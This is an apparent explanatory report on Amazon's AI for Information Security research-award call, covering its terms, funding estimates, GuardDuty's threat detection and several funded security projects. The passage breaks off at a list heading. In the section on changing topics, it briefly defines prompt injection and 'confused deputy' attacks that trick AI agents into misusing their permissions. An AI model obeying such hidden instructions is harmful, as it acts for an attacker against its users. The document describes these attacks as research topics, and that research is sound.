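# The Amazon Research Awards call on AI for Information Security and the projects it has funded

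## How the call works: applications, awards and cycles

Amazon funds university researchers through a programme called Amazon Research Awards (ARA). For each themed call, Amazon publishes a topic, academics send in short proposals, and Amazon staff choose which ones to fund. The AI for Information Security call has run since 2020 and covers research that combines machine learning and computer security. Scientists on GuardDuty, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that monitors customers' cloud accounts for attacks, say their team funds the call. A typical award pays for one or two graduate students for a year.

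Amazon counted 2019 as the fifth year of the Amazon Research Awards (ARA) in its call for proposals that year (Amazon Science, *2019 Amazon Research Awards CFP launch announcement*, 2019), which puts the programme's start in 2015. ARA funded 18 projects in 2016, 49 in 2017 and 82 in 2018. One of the 11 themes for 2019 combined security with privacy and abuse prevention. In 2020 ARA merged with a sister scheme, the AWS Machine Learning Research Awards, according to an old Amazon Research Awards FAQ, and AI for Information Security became a separate call. The 2020 round produced 100 awards across five calls, nearly twice the previous year's number (Amazon Science, *2020 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced*, 2021).

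### One proposal from start to finish

Amazon Science's *29 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced*, the list for spring 2022, includes Zhou Li of the University of California, Irvine, for a project on tracing how attacks unfold. The list does not sort awards by call, but of the five calls in that cycle, only AI for Information Security fits the project's subject. Amazon Science's *Call for proposals* gives 15 July 2022 as the deadline and December 2022 as the date for decision letters. Amazon has not published the amount of Li's award. For the fall 2021 cycle, Amazon Science's *AI for Information Security call for proposals* (2021) set average ceilings of $80,000 in cash and $20,000 in AWS credits, which are vouchers for computing on Amazon's cloud.

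The spring 2025 terms, as given in Boston University's *Funding Opportunity*, required the lead applicant to be a full-time faculty member or a permanent researcher at an organisation with US charity status. The fall 2021 rules, which the grant-listing site fundsforNGOs reproduced, excluded Amazon employees, the close family of anyone ineligible, and anyone who had taken part in a cloud purchase involving AWS. That last exclusion is presumably meant to keep a gift from looking like a reward to a customer. The programme was also void in Cuba, Iran, Syria, North Korea, Sudan and Crimea.

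One faculty member submits each proposal and supervises the student or postdoc it funds. The faculty member can mention colleagues in the proposal. A researcher can submit only one proposal per deadline. Under the terms in the old FAQ, they could enter it in up to two calls, and it might still be picked up under a third. Naming an Amazon employee who knows the applicant's work is optional.

Proposals were limited to four pages in 2019, and later calls have required a set template. The proposal includes a budget in US dollars, which Amazon expects to cover one or two graduate students or a postdoc, plus some travel and equipment. Applicants requesting credits must give an amount and a brief justification, and list the AWS products and public datasets the project would use.

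Amazon accepts no duty of confidentiality towards proposals, tells applicants to leave out confidential material, and reserves the right to implement similar ideas without owing anybody anything. These terms cover rejected proposals as well as funded ones. Companies commonly use such terms to protect themselves when they may already be working on the same idea, but they give a researcher with an unpublished method a reason to describe it loosely.

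An internal awards panel then reviews the proposals for scientific quality and potential impact on the research community. In the first call, Amazon Science's *AI for Information Security call for proposals*, ARA was to make the funding decisions. In the fall 2024 call, Amazon Science's *AI for Information Security call for proposals* (2024), the decisions belonged to "AI for Information Security", which suggests that the sponsoring team now has the final word. Under the old FAQ, applicants should get an answer about three months after the deadline, but the wait has ranged from about three months (fall 2025) to five (fall 2021 and spring 2022).

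Successful applicants learn of their award by email, usually with a form and a gift letter attached. The University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards* (2026) warns faculty not to sign the letter, because only the university's designated signatory may do so. The money comes through the university's gift office and doesn't require the internal paperwork that a research contract would. The award is an "unrestricted gift", which means that Amazon gives the institution money for the researcher's work but does not contract for particular results.

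The panel also assigns each project an Amazon research contact who offers advice, and Amazon encourages recipients to talk with the contact regularly. In 2019 Amazon said the contact also monitors progress. Recipients may attend Amazon events and training sessions and use Amazon's public datasets (more than 700 by fall 2024), but they get no access to non-public data. This matters a good deal to security researchers, because the private logs of real cloud customers would best test an attack detector.

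After making an award, Amazon asks recipients to acknowledge ARA's support "to the extent deemed reasonable", tell ARA about papers, talks, code and data releases, and send updates through surveys or reports. Recipients can also work with ARA on a public statement about the project. Amazon encourages them to publish and to release their code as open source.

The gift transfers no intellectual property to Amazon and grants it no licence, so the rights to the results stay with the university and its researchers, under whatever rules they have between themselves. Amazon does not extend an award beyond its year, so a researcher who wants to continue has to apply again. Li did so, and Amazon Science's *63 Amazon Research Award recipients announced*, the list for spring 2025, includes a second Li project in the same line of work.

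### The money

Cash awards are "no more than $80,000 USD on average", a limit that was the same in the first call in 2020 and in fall 2025. Because the limit is an average, Amazon can give one project more than $80,000 if others get less. ARA overall was already offering up to $80,000 in 2019, so inflation has been reducing the award's real value for years.

Amazon does not pay overhead, the percentage that universities normally add to a grant for buildings and administration. But the University of Washington tells its faculty to fit its "gift assessment", a levy on donations, within the $80,000 award cap, so part of the award can still pay for administration.

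Credits are the part of the award that has grown. The average ceiling was $20,000 in 2020 and again in fall 2021. After spring 2022, Amazon left the theme out of two cycles, fall 2022 and spring 2023, the second of which had only a call on generative AI. When AI for Information Security returned in fall 2023, the ceiling was $40,000, according to ResearchConnect's *Amazon Research Awards (ARA) Launches Autumn 2023 Calls* (2023). The ceiling therefore doubled after fall 2021 and by fall 2023. The Automated Reasoning call in the fall 2023 cycle stayed at $20,000, so the increase did not apply to all ARA calls.

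The call still offered $40,000 in computing credits in fall 2025, according to the University of Manitoba's *AI for Information Security*. This was the lowest amount among that cycle's calls, for which the University of Central Florida's *Call for proposals* (2025) lists credits of $40,000 to $250,000.

### The cycles so far

Amazon has changed several of its recipient lists since first publishing them, and the total has gone up each time. Amazon Science's fall 2021 list, *75 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced*, still has a caption with the earlier figure of 74. The web address of its fall 2023 list, *105 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced*, contains the number 99, and the address of its fall 2024 list, *75 Amazon Research Award recipients announced*, contains 70. The University of Washington's copy of the fall 2025 announcement, *Amazon Research Awards recipients announced*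 (2026), has 68 names, while Amazon Science's *Fall 2025 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* now has 70. The table uses the current versions.

| Cycle | Submissions | Decisions | Recipients, this call | Projects, this call | Recipients, all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Closed; dates not given | March 2021 | Not sorted by call | Not sorted by call | 100 |
| Fall 2021 | 16 August to 8 October 2021 | March 2022 | Not sorted by call | Not sorted by call | 75 |
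| Spring 2022 | Closed 15 July 2022 | December 2022 | Not sorted by call | Not sorted by call | 29 |
| Fall 2023 | Closed 13 November 2023 | March 2024 | 5 | 4 | 105 |
| Spring 2024 | Closed 7 May 2024 | Date not given | 6 | 5 | 10 (with winter 2024) |
| Fall 2024 | 25 September to 13 November 2024 | March 2025 | 5 | 4 | 75 |
| Spring 2025 | Closed 7 May 2025 | Date not given | 8 | 5 | 63 |
| Fall 2025 | Closed 12 November 2025 | February 2026 | 5 | 4 | 70 |
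| Spring 2026 | Closed 13 May 2026 | Date not given | No list found | No list found | No list found |

The project titles from the first three cycles suggest which awards belong to this call, but not reliably enough to count them. In the 2020 list, Dawn Song's "Knowledge-enhanced cyber threat hunting" almost certainly belongs to it, but a project on evaluating machine learning for robustness, fairness and privacy could have been funded under either this call or AWS AI. Fall 2021 awards are even harder to assign because Amazon ran a separate call on device security and privacy in the same cycle.

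The University of British Columbia's *Amazon Research Awards* (2026) confirms that the spring 2026 cycle included AI for Information Security. That notice gives a deadline of 6 May and Amazon's current list gives 13 May, so applicants probably got an extra week. Amazon does not appear to have announced the recipients by early December 2026. The fall 2025 list came out around six months after that cycle closed, so this is not especially late.

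A fall 2026 cycle was open from 1 October to 11 November, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon Research Awards opens Fall 2026 call for proposals* (2026). It is unclear whether AI for Information Security was part of it.

### How much money this comes to

Amazon publishes no total for the call, but the five sorted lists allow an estimate. From fall 2023 to fall 2025, they contain 22 projects and 29 recipient entries, as seven projects have two recipients each, often at different universities. The cash comes to about $1.8 million at $80,000 per project, or about $2.3 million at $80,000 per recipient.

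The lower figure seems more likely. Under ARA's rules, one faculty member submits each proposal, with a budget for one or two students, and it would be odd if listing a second person under the same project title doubled the sum. But Amazon counts both people as award recipients and does not explain how it pays for a shared project.

Both figures are upper estimates because they assume that the average award equalled the stated maximum. They also assume that the spring 2025 maximum matched that of the other four cycles. Credits at $40,000 each would add between $0.9 million and $1.2 million at face value, though credits for its own cloud cost Amazon less than that to provide. If the three earlier cycles also funded four or five projects each, the cash total since 2020 would be about $2.8 million, but this estimate is much rougher than the others.

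The call is a small part of ARA by any of these counts. Its 29 entries are about 9% of the 323 recipients Amazon lists for the same period.

The estimate has to rely on award ceilings because Amazon does not publish what each project received. It does not publish the number of applicants either, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. Baris Coskun, a senior principal scientist with GuardDuty, mentioned "a large number of high-quality proposals" in Amazon Science's *10 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced*, the spring 2024 list, and the announcements give no more detail than that. Amazon says it receives too many proposals to give detailed reasons for rejections, so rejected applicants have to guess whether the panel doubted the science or wanted a different topic.

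## The AWS team behind the call and the problems it lists

Most topics in the AI for Information Security call are problems that any threat-detection service like GuardDuty faces, and the worst is false alarms.

### How GuardDuty works

When a customer turns GuardDuty on, it starts reading three kinds of log without further setup, according to AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources*:

- CloudTrail management events, which record commands that change how an account is set up, such as giving a role new permissions. Each record shows who issued the command, when, and from which IP address.
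- VPC flow logs, which record network traffic to and from the customer's virtual servers.
- DNS query logs, which record the domain names those servers look up.

GuardDuty works from its own copy of these streams, so the customer's logging settings do not affect it. This is useful because an intruder may try to turn logging off. However, the DNS logs do not include queries sent to an outside lookup service, such as Google's, so GuardDuty cannot analyze them.

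GuardDuty extracts certain fields from the logs to build profiles of normal behaviour, and then discards the logs. Some events, such as changes to user permissions, affect the whole account, and the service copies them into every geographical region where the customer has enabled it. AWS recommends enabling GuardDuty even in regions the customer doesn't use, since attackers can create servers there.

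Customers can pay for optional plans that cover more sources, including database logins, stored files and activity inside a server's operating system. AWS's *What is Amazon GuardDuty?* also describes an AI Protection plan. The plan looks for unusual use of AI models that customers run on AWS and for "cost harvesting" attacks, in which an intruder presumably runs models at the victim's expense.

The simplest form of detection compares the logs with lists of known malicious IP addresses, domains and file hashes (short fingerprints of files). This works for threats already catalogued, but an attacker can rent a new server with an address that isn't on any list. Customers can also switch on ready-made rules that each look for one known attack technique in the CloudTrail records.

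GuardDuty uses machine learning to catch what the lists miss. *Amazon GuardDuty introduces new machine learning capability* (AWS, 2021) describes a model, added in March 2021, that continuously learns the pattern of commands in an account and uses probabilities to separate malicious activity from activity that is only unusual. AWS (2023) announced a similar approach for Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers. Its model of normal behaviour includes how the containers are configured and an autonomous system number, which identifies a network on the internet. The model can flag a user who reads secrets they don't normally read, or a container built from an image that is rare in that account.

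An attacker who steals an employee's access key might connect from an address that isn't on any threat list. The attacker might then create a new user to keep access, and take a snapshot of a database to copy it. AWS says on its security blog that its model can help detect both actions. Each could also look like routine administration, so another component, Extended Threat Detection, looks for suspicious sequences of events across resources and over time.

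The customer receives a "finding", an alert with details of the suspected threat and the resources it may have affected. Findings appear on a dashboard, and customers can pass them to other AWS tools that rank alerts, help with investigations or trigger an automatic response. The customer usually still has to work out whether the attack is real.

### GuardDuty scientists and the call

The evidence that GuardDuty's scientists are behind the call comes from two award announcements. Amazon does not mention GuardDuty in the call itself. In the first call, in 2020, Amazon Science wrote only that "our security services use machine learning".

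In Amazon Science's spring 2024 announcement, Baris Coskun of GuardDuty referred to "our AI for Cybersecurity call for proposals" and said that ARA lets the team "engage with a broader academic community". Wei Ding, an applied science manager at GuardDuty, said more explicitly in the fall 2025 announcement that "our team has funded security research" since 2020.

"Our team" could mean GuardDuty's scientists or a larger group within AWS security. But the call began in 2020, and both speakers work on GuardDuty, so it is reasonable to treat GuardDuty's scientists as the sponsor. The call is broader than their product. For example, every topic list discussed below includes finding flaws in software, which is a different task from detecting an attack in progress.

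### Why false alarms are such a problem

The following numbers are invented. A detection service checks a billion events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches all 100 and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the harmless events. But 0.01% of a billion is 100,000, so:

share of alarms that are real = 100 / (100 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking one day's alarms would take more than 8,000 hours. The detector already catches every attack, so the only way to improve that ratio is to reduce false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in ten thousand to one in ten million.

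Real services filter and group alarms before anybody sees them, and GuardDuty's rates may be very different from these. On its security blog, AWS reported that a newer model cut alerts about anomalous account activity by over 50% on average and expanded monitoring coverage by over 300%. In the invented example, halving the false alarms would only improve the odds from one in 1,000 to one in 500. AWS also said that the new alerts were more likely to represent real attacks, but the two percentages don't show how much more likely, or whether the new model missed attacks that the old one caught.

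The rarity of malicious events also explains why Amazon asks for research on scarce and unreliable labels. In the example, a model that called every event harmless would be right 99.99999% of the time but catch nothing, so accuracy is a nearly useless measure. The model would also have only 100 malicious events a day to learn from, perhaps of several kinds. Zero-shot and one-shot learning are meant to recognise a new kind of attack from no examples or from one. Weakly supervised learning replaces experts' careful labels with approximate ones that are easier to produce, such as those from a rule of thumb.

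Approximate labels are risky when attacks are this rare. If a rule of thumb mislabelled 0.01% of the harmless events as malicious, the training data would contain 1,000 false examples of an attack for every real one, and a model trained on it could mostly learn the rule's mistakes.

Graph methods use the connections between events. A graph of cloud activity might have users, servers and files as its nodes, with a line wherever one acts on another. Suppose the service alerts an analyst only when the detector flags three connected events. If the detector's errors were independent, the chance of it wrongly flagging three given harmless events would be 0.0001³, or one in a trillion. In practice, a new employee or a software release can produce dozens of odd but connected events in an afternoon, so the errors are not independent and the benefit is much smaller.

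GuardDuty's scientists are not the only ones interested in this. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (Nandan and Brautbar, 2026) describes a trial in which the security company CrowdStrike tested a model that learns from such connections in CloudTrail logs. The model gives each event an anomaly score and adapts as the organisation changes, without periodic retraining. But Nandan and Brautbar could evaluate only the events that the model flagged, so they could not estimate how many attacks it missed. Other tests of detectors on live logs are likely to have the same problem, since nobody has a complete list of the attacks in them.

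Causal inference, which tries to establish what caused what, might help with the connected false alarms. A software release can lead to new commands, extra network traffic and unusual logins. A detector that has only learned which events usually occur together may raise an alarm for each one, whereas a causal model could in principle trace them all to the release and raise none. It could also help an investigator find the first step of a real attack. But logs mostly record what happened and in what order, and a researcher can't easily run experiments on a customer's account to find out what caused the events.

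### How the topics changed

Amazon listed eight topics in 2020 and repeated all eight in fall 2021. Seven were about using machine learning for security, and the eighth was about protecting data privacy in the cloud. None mentioned attacks on machine learning systems.

By spring 2024 Amazon had added the theme "Securing generative AI and foundation models" to the call, as listed in Tel Aviv University's *AI for Information Security Amazon Research Awards (ARA) Call for Proposals* (2024). Foundation models are large models, such as language models, that developers adapt to many tasks. Amazon probably added the theme in fall 2023 or spring 2024. The spring 2022 deadline fell before ChatGPT's release, and Amazon left the theme out of the next two cycles.

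Amazon Science kept the same 11 headings in fall 2024. The table's spring 2025 column draws on the University of Manitoba, and its spring 2026 column draws on Granted AI, a grant-listing site that copied Amazon's text. The table leaves out five topics that every list includes: cloud threat detection, malware, software vulnerabilities, graphs, and noisy labels.

| Topic | 2020 and fall 2021 | Spring and fall 2024 | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
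|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Zero-shot and one-shot learning | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Data privacy in the cloud | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI or foundation models for security | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Securing generative AI and foundation models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI agents for security work | No | No | Yes | Yes |
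| Incident response using AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Securing AI agents | No | No | No | Yes |
| Secure code generation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Total number of topics | 8 | 11 | 10 | 14 |

Much of the recent change concerns AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools. In spring 2025 Amazon wanted agents that do security work. By spring 2026 it also wanted research on securing the agents by limiting what they may access, protecting the tools they use, and preventing "confused deputy" attacks, in which someone tricks an agent into doing something that the agent has permission to do but the attacker doesn't. Amazon's interest in securing agents probably dates from fall 2025, since Ding mentioned "agentic AI security" and threat detection in agentic systems in a statement about that cycle's awards, in nearly the same words as the spring 2026 list.

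Most of the call is still about using AI to defend other systems. Of the 14 topics in spring 2026, three are wholly about securing AI and a fourth, threat detection in agentic systems and cloud environments, is partly about it. Amazon no longer lists data privacy in the cloud as a separate topic, but under securing models it now includes anonymisation and preventing trained models from leaking data.

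Adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs crafted to fool it, is not a named topic on any of these lists. This is a little surprising in a security call, because attackers have good reason to disguise malware or stolen-account activity so that a detector passes it as harmless. But researchers could propose such work under malware or threat detection, and since 2024 under securing AI models. Amazon also funds subjects that it doesn't name. Prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, is not named on the spring 2025 or spring 2026 lists, but a fall 2025 award went to a project on it.

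### Whether the research reaches AWS

GuardDuty now monitors AI models and agents that customers run on AWS, and Amazon now uses the call to ask academics how to detect threats in such systems. AWS customers started using AI agents, which alone would explain both changes, so the similarity doesn't show that one led to the other.

Neither Coskun nor Ding named a product feature, a joint paper or a hire that came out of an award. Ding said that the funded research "solves some of the biggest challenges for the industry", but gave no example. AWS doesn't credit any academic project in its introductory guide to GuardDuty, though a user guide would hardly be expected to. Coskun's and Ding's statements are good evidence that GuardDuty's scientists fund the research, but very weak evidence that GuardDuty uses it.

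The team could learn of useful results from a recipient's papers and code, the project's Amazon contact, or the talks that Amazon encourages recipients to give at its offices. An engineer could pick up an idea from any of these without there being a public record of it. If a university patented a method, however, AWS would presumably need a licence like any other company.

### Influence on academic research

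A company can influence research by choosing which topics to fund, without interfering with anyone's results. Academics need money for their students, and they can see from a published list which proposals have a chance. Two of the fall 2023 titles listed by Amazon Science, "Causal Anomaly Detection from Non-stationary Time-series in the Cloud" and "Harnessing the Power of Weakly-Supervised Graph Representation Learning for Cybersecurity", read almost like combinations of Amazon's topics.

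This might only mean that people who already worked on causal inference or graphs were the most likely to apply. A good test of whether the funding changed anyone's research direction would compare recipients' publications before and after their awards with those of rejected applicants, but Amazon does not name the rejected applicants.

Amazon's terms partly address the concern. The award is a gift with no deliverables, so the company has little contractual power to suppress a result it dislikes, and Amazon Science encourages recipients to publish. But the terms don't address the choice of topics, and a researcher who has to reapply after a year has some reason to avoid annoying the sponsor.

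The call funds so few projects per cycle that its effect on the field is probably small, and problems like noisy labels matter to anyone who builds attack detectors. The details of the call show Amazon's commercial interests more clearly. Recipients can spend their credits only on AWS, so their students learn to work on Amazon's cloud. In fall 2024 Amazon also narrowed the malware topic from any kind of malware research to work "with a focus on cloud environments or devices".

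## Projects that use AI to detect attacks and find flaws in software

Judging by their titles, at least 15 of the 22 projects that Amazon has funded under the call since fall 2023 use AI to protect other systems. Their findings are harder to identify. University labs often have several funders at once, so a professor's paper on the subject of an award may not have come from that award. The connection is more reliable if the paper acknowledges the award or its author links the two elsewhere.

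*Kairos* (2023), a paper on intrusion detection that award recipient Thomas Pasquier co-wrote, is very close in subject to his award. But its acknowledgements name Canadian and US public funders and not Amazon, and its first version came out before Amazon made the award, so the similar subject doesn't establish that Amazon funded it. Checking acknowledgements probably misses some funded work too, because Amazon asks recipients to acknowledge its support but doesn't require it.

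### Tracing attacks through logs

Zhou Li's awards from spring 2022 and spring 2025 are both for work on tracing attacks. The first was worth $80,000 in cash and $20,000 in credits (Brandt, 2023, *UCI Engineering Computer Scientist Wins Amazon Research Award*). Li gives the example of a leaked document, where an investigator works back from the leak through the logs, perhaps to an employee who clicked on a malicious link.

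Researchers do this with a provenance graph. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and each edge is one interaction between two of them, marked with its type and time. Jiang, Bilot and colleagues (2025), in *Orthrus*, use a short log from the web server Nginx as an illustration:

1. Nginx receives data from the address IP1.
2. Nginx opens the file index.html.
3. Nginx reads index.html.
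4. Nginx sends data to IP1.
5. Nginx closes index.html.

The graph has three nodes and five edges, and it shows a server delivering a web page. Suppose the log then continues with three invented events:

6. Nginx starts a shell, a program that runs commands.
7. The shell reads customers.db.
8. The shell sends data to a new address, IP2.

An investigator who learns that customer data reached IP2 can follow the edges backwards. The shell sent the data, Nginx started the shell, and Nginx had earlier received data from IP1, so the attack probably came from IP1. The times of the events matter because nothing Nginx received after event 6 could have made it start the shell.

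This is easy with eight events, but real graphs can grow to millions of nodes and edges. A busy server might have received data from thousands of addresses before event 6, and the graph alone doesn't show which of them the attack came from.

In the first project, Li's team planned to develop graph-learning models that would be more accurate and harder for skilled attackers to fool. Brandt describes the plan but no results. Amazon Science gives only a title for the second project, "Precise and Analyst-friendly Attack Provenance on Audit Logs with LLM". The project's likely motive is that provenance graphs are slow to process and hard for people to interpret, two problems that *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) also identifies.

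*Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) illustrates how a language model might help, though it is not known to have come from Li's award. Its system, ANCHOR, collects unusual events into queues of evidence, gives the model information about the deployment, and keeps a running record of the case. On six datasets from DARPA, the US defence research agency, ANCHOR did better overall than earlier methods at recovering traces of attacks and identifying which stage of the attack each belonged to. Investigating a full day of logs cost on the order of dollars in model fees.

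Pasquier, at the University of British Columbia, received a fall 2023 award for "Building Robust Provenance-based Intrusion Detection", which aims to detect attacks. Pasquier and colleagues train a model on harmless activity to predict which type of interaction connects two nodes, and use its prediction error as a suspicion score. A standard error measure is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the interaction type that occurred. An interaction with a predicted probability of 90% scores about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1% scores about 6.9.

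The detector flags nodes whose scores pass a threshold. In Orthrus, one of the group's detectors, the threshold is the highest score in a set of validation data. An analyst therefore doesn't have to pick the threshold, but a single very odd, harmless event in that data would raise it and make real attacks harder to catch.

The group's most useful finding is that many earlier papers reporting near-perfect detection had counted too much of the graph as malicious when testing their detectors (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025, *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*). One method labels everything within two steps of a node involved in the attack as malicious. In the example above, index.html is two steps from the shell, so flagging this harmless web page would count as a correct detection. The group checked the DARPA data by hand and found between 41 and 123 malicious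 nodes per dataset, where earlier work had labelled thousands.

Under the stricter count, Orthrus found at least one node of every attack in six datasets, with fewer false positives than the five detectors the group compared it with. An analyst with one good lead can trace the rest of an attack. Orthrus also cut the number of nodes that an analyst must inspect "by several orders of magnitude", according to the abstract of *ORTHRUS* (2025). That reduction matters because an analyst with 10,000 leads will probably give up.

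In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading detectors in a common framework and compared them with simpler designs. The experiments took more than 453 days of computing time. A small neural network called Velox, which uses only text such as file paths, command lines and IP addresses, matched or beat the others on five of seven DARPA datasets. Velox does not use a graph neural network, the most computationally demanding part of many of these systems.

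This could mean that much of the complexity in the field's methods is unnecessary. It could also mean that the DARPA data are too easy, as Bilot and Pasquier suspect, because the harmless background activity is synthetic and the attacks are conspicuous. If malicious files have telltale names, a model that reads names will do well, but an attacker might evade it by choosing ordinary ones. The second explanation seems at least as likely as the first, and telling them apart would require better data.

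Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026) point out in *PIDSMaker* that the datasets also rarely label events that are unusual but harmless, such as software updates and maintenance. This gap matters for a service like GuardDuty because detectors often give these events high scores, making them a likely source of the false alarms that overwhelm analysts. Results also vary between runs of the same detector with the same settings, yet most studies report a single run. PIDSMaker, the group's free testing framework, runs an experiment five times by default to measure this variation.

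It is unclear whether Amazon funded any of this work. The subject and timing fit Pasquier's award, but Bilot and Pasquier's article does not mention Amazon, and the PIDSMaker paper has no acknowledgements section.

Z. Berkay Celik of Purdue University works on shrinking the logs. Amazon Science lists Celik's spring 2024 project as "Time-Preserving Audit Log Reduction", aimed at precise investigation and anomaly detection, but gives no results. The Nginx example shows why preserving time would matter. Suppose IP1 contacts Nginx before and after the shell starts, and a compression tool merges the two contacts into one entry with the later time. An investigator would then wrongly rule out IP1 as the source of the attack.

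### Changing data, wrong labels and false alarms

A detector's training data go out of date. Attackers rewrite their malware and companies change their software, so both malicious and normal activity look different a year later. Researchers call this concept drift. The data can also contain wrong labels, a separate problem called label noise.

Several early Amazon awards dealt with these problems. Amazon Science's 2020 list includes Gang Wang of the University of Illinois, for a project to counter drift by synthesising data in advance. Its fall 2021 list includes David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, for work on malware detectors that withstand drift, and Tudor Dumitras of the University of Maryland, for work on label noise and variable malware behaviour. Amazon did not sort its early lists by call, so they don't show whether the AI for Information Security call funded these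 projects, though all three fit it well.

The call funded a shared spring 2024 project by Kaize Ding of Northwestern University and Yue Zhao of the University of Southern California, who later won another award for securing AI agents. The project is on "label-efficient" anomaly detection in graphs, which needs few labelled examples. It also covers automation and explanation. An explanation would help an analyst dismiss a false alarm faster.

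Christopher Kruegel of the University of California, Santa Barbara, received an award in the same cycle for reducing false positives with "context-adaptive classification". Amazon has published no details beyond the title. A fall 2024 project by Roberto Perdisci of the University of Georgia uses a related idea, and the university has described that project in slightly more detail.

Suppose a company's software-testing account starts 500 virtual servers a day and its payroll account starts none. Forty new servers in a morning would be routine for the testing account but alarming for the payroll account. A detector that uses one model of normal activity for the whole company will tend either to miss the payroll attack or to keep flagging the testers. The company could train a separate model for each account, but it might need thousands of them, and many accounts would have too little data.

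Contextual learning uses one model for all the accounts and gives it the context as an extra input. The model estimates p(x | c), the probability of activity x in context c, instead of p(x), the overall probability of x. Choosing the context is the hard part. A context that is too broad again groups the payroll account with the testers, while one that is too narrow leaves the model almost no examples to learn from.

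Perdisci's project, ContextADBench, is a set of benchmarks for detectors of this kind. Common tests would be useful because Pasquier's group found that results depend heavily on how researchers label and split their data. *School of Computing faculty member receives Amazon Research Award*, from the UGA School of Computing, contains no results.

The idea for the project came from AWS, where Perdisci's doctoral student Spencer King first encountered contextual learning as an intern in summer 2024. The call closed that November, and Amazon then paid the university to develop the idea. The internship may also have helped the application, since King had seen a problem that AWS cared about.

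### Finding and removing software flaws

Michalis Polychronakis of Stony Brook University has the clearest published result from the call. His fall 2023 award was worth about $100,000 including credits, according to the university's *Amazon Funding is Moving Research Forward*. That is less than the $120,000 total of the cycle's average ceilings.

The SafeTrans project translates programs from C to Rust. C lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and attackers have exploited this for decades. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do this. But companies have enormous amounts of C, and rewriting it by hand would be slow and expensive.

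*SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges both the US Office of Naval Research and the Amazon Research Awards, so it meets the test for funded work. Co-author Baris Coskun is the GuardDuty scientist who spoke about the call in the spring 2024 announcement. A footnote describes the work as unrelated to Coskun's position at Amazon. The paper is good evidence that people behind the call work closely with at least one recipient, but not that AWS uses the result.

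SafeTrans works as follows:

1. A language model translates the C program into Rust.
2. The Rust compiler checks the translation. If it finds errors, SafeTrans sends the error messages back to the model and requests a correction, up to five times.
3. If the program still won't compile, SafeTrans adds advice on whichever of the eight most common errors are present, with examples of wrong and corrected code.
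4. SafeTrans runs the compiled program on test cases. If it fails, the model gets up to five more attempts to repair it.

The team tried this with six language models on 2,653 C programs, mostly short solutions to programming-contest problems. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, translated 54% correctly on the first attempt and 80% after repairs. DeepSeek-V3 went from 49% to 79%. The smaller models also improved substantially but remained well behind.

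Getting the code to compile was easier than getting it to pass its tests. On GPT-4o's first attempts, 558 programs didn't compile. Repair fixed 522 of them, but only 43% of those then passed all their tests. Compiler errors show a model where its code breaks Rust's rules, but not where the code does something different from the original.

Farrukh and colleagues also checked whether security flaws remained after translation. A verification tool found 10,375 potential flaws in the original C programs. Three automatic checkers found none in the Rust versions, but the team examined some of the translations by hand and found flaws that the checkers had missed.

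Many were arithmetic overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space available. Rust catches these in debugging mode but, by default, not in finished software. Only 0.15% of the correct translations used the functions that would have caught them. The team checked only overflows and null pointers (references to nothing) by hand and did not give an overall survival rate.

In one case GPT-4o introduced a bug when translating a C program into Rust. The C code used a loop that counted down to move existing entries along before inserting a new one. GPT-4o replaced it with a loop over a reversed range from 1 to 0, which is empty in Rust. The loop therefore never ran, the entries didn't move, and the program later crashed on a null pointer. The Rust code compiled because GPT-4o had put the relevant part in an "unsafe" block, where the compiler relaxes some of its rules.

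The 80% figure is of limited use today because current models are far stronger than GPT-4o and contest programs are much smaller than the software companies need to convert. The tests covered about 87% of the lines in the programs, so some translations that passed may still be wrong. SafeTrans also produced safe Rust versions of two real C libraries, but could only partly verify that they worked. More recent work such as *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) tries to improve translations by retrieving reference material and adding it to the prompt.

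The result on overflows will probably hold up better, because a faithful translation can reproduce the original's overflow. A stronger translator doesn't solve this problem unless somebody also asks it to look for flaws.

Language models can find flaws in important software. In 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, before the faulty code reached an official release. In 2025 OpenAI announced Aardvark, an agent that searches code for flaws and proposes fixes. An academic group with $80,000 would struggle to compete with those companies at finding flaws.

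Two of the call's recent projects seem to focus on the work before or after a flaw is found. One is "Exploit-driven AI Agents for vulnerability detection verification", for which Adriana Sejfia of the University of Edinburgh received a fall 2025 award. Judging by the title, the agents would try to exploit a suspected flaw to confirm it. This would help maintainers who receive more AI-written bug reports than they can check. A working exploit proves that the flaw is real, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the code is safe, since a better attacker might succeed.

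Aanjhan Ranganathan and Ziming Zhao of Northeastern University won a joint award in spring 2025 for "Understanding How LLMs Hack: Interpretable Vulnerability Detection and Remediation". If they can show why a model flags a piece of code as vulnerable, a programmer could judge the warning without repeating the whole analysis. Amazon's announcements include no findings from the project.

### Other defensive projects

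Christopher Amato and Alina Oprea of Northeastern University received a fall 2024 award to defend cloud platforms with multi-agent reinforcement learning. In this method, several programs learn to work together by trial and error, each earning rewards for good outcomes. One might watch logins while another isolates infected servers. The programs would presumably train in a simulation, since they would not be allowed to practise on a live cloud, and a defence that works there may fail against attackers who behave differently from the simulated ones. Amazon Science lists the project's title but no results.

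The remaining defensive projects are:

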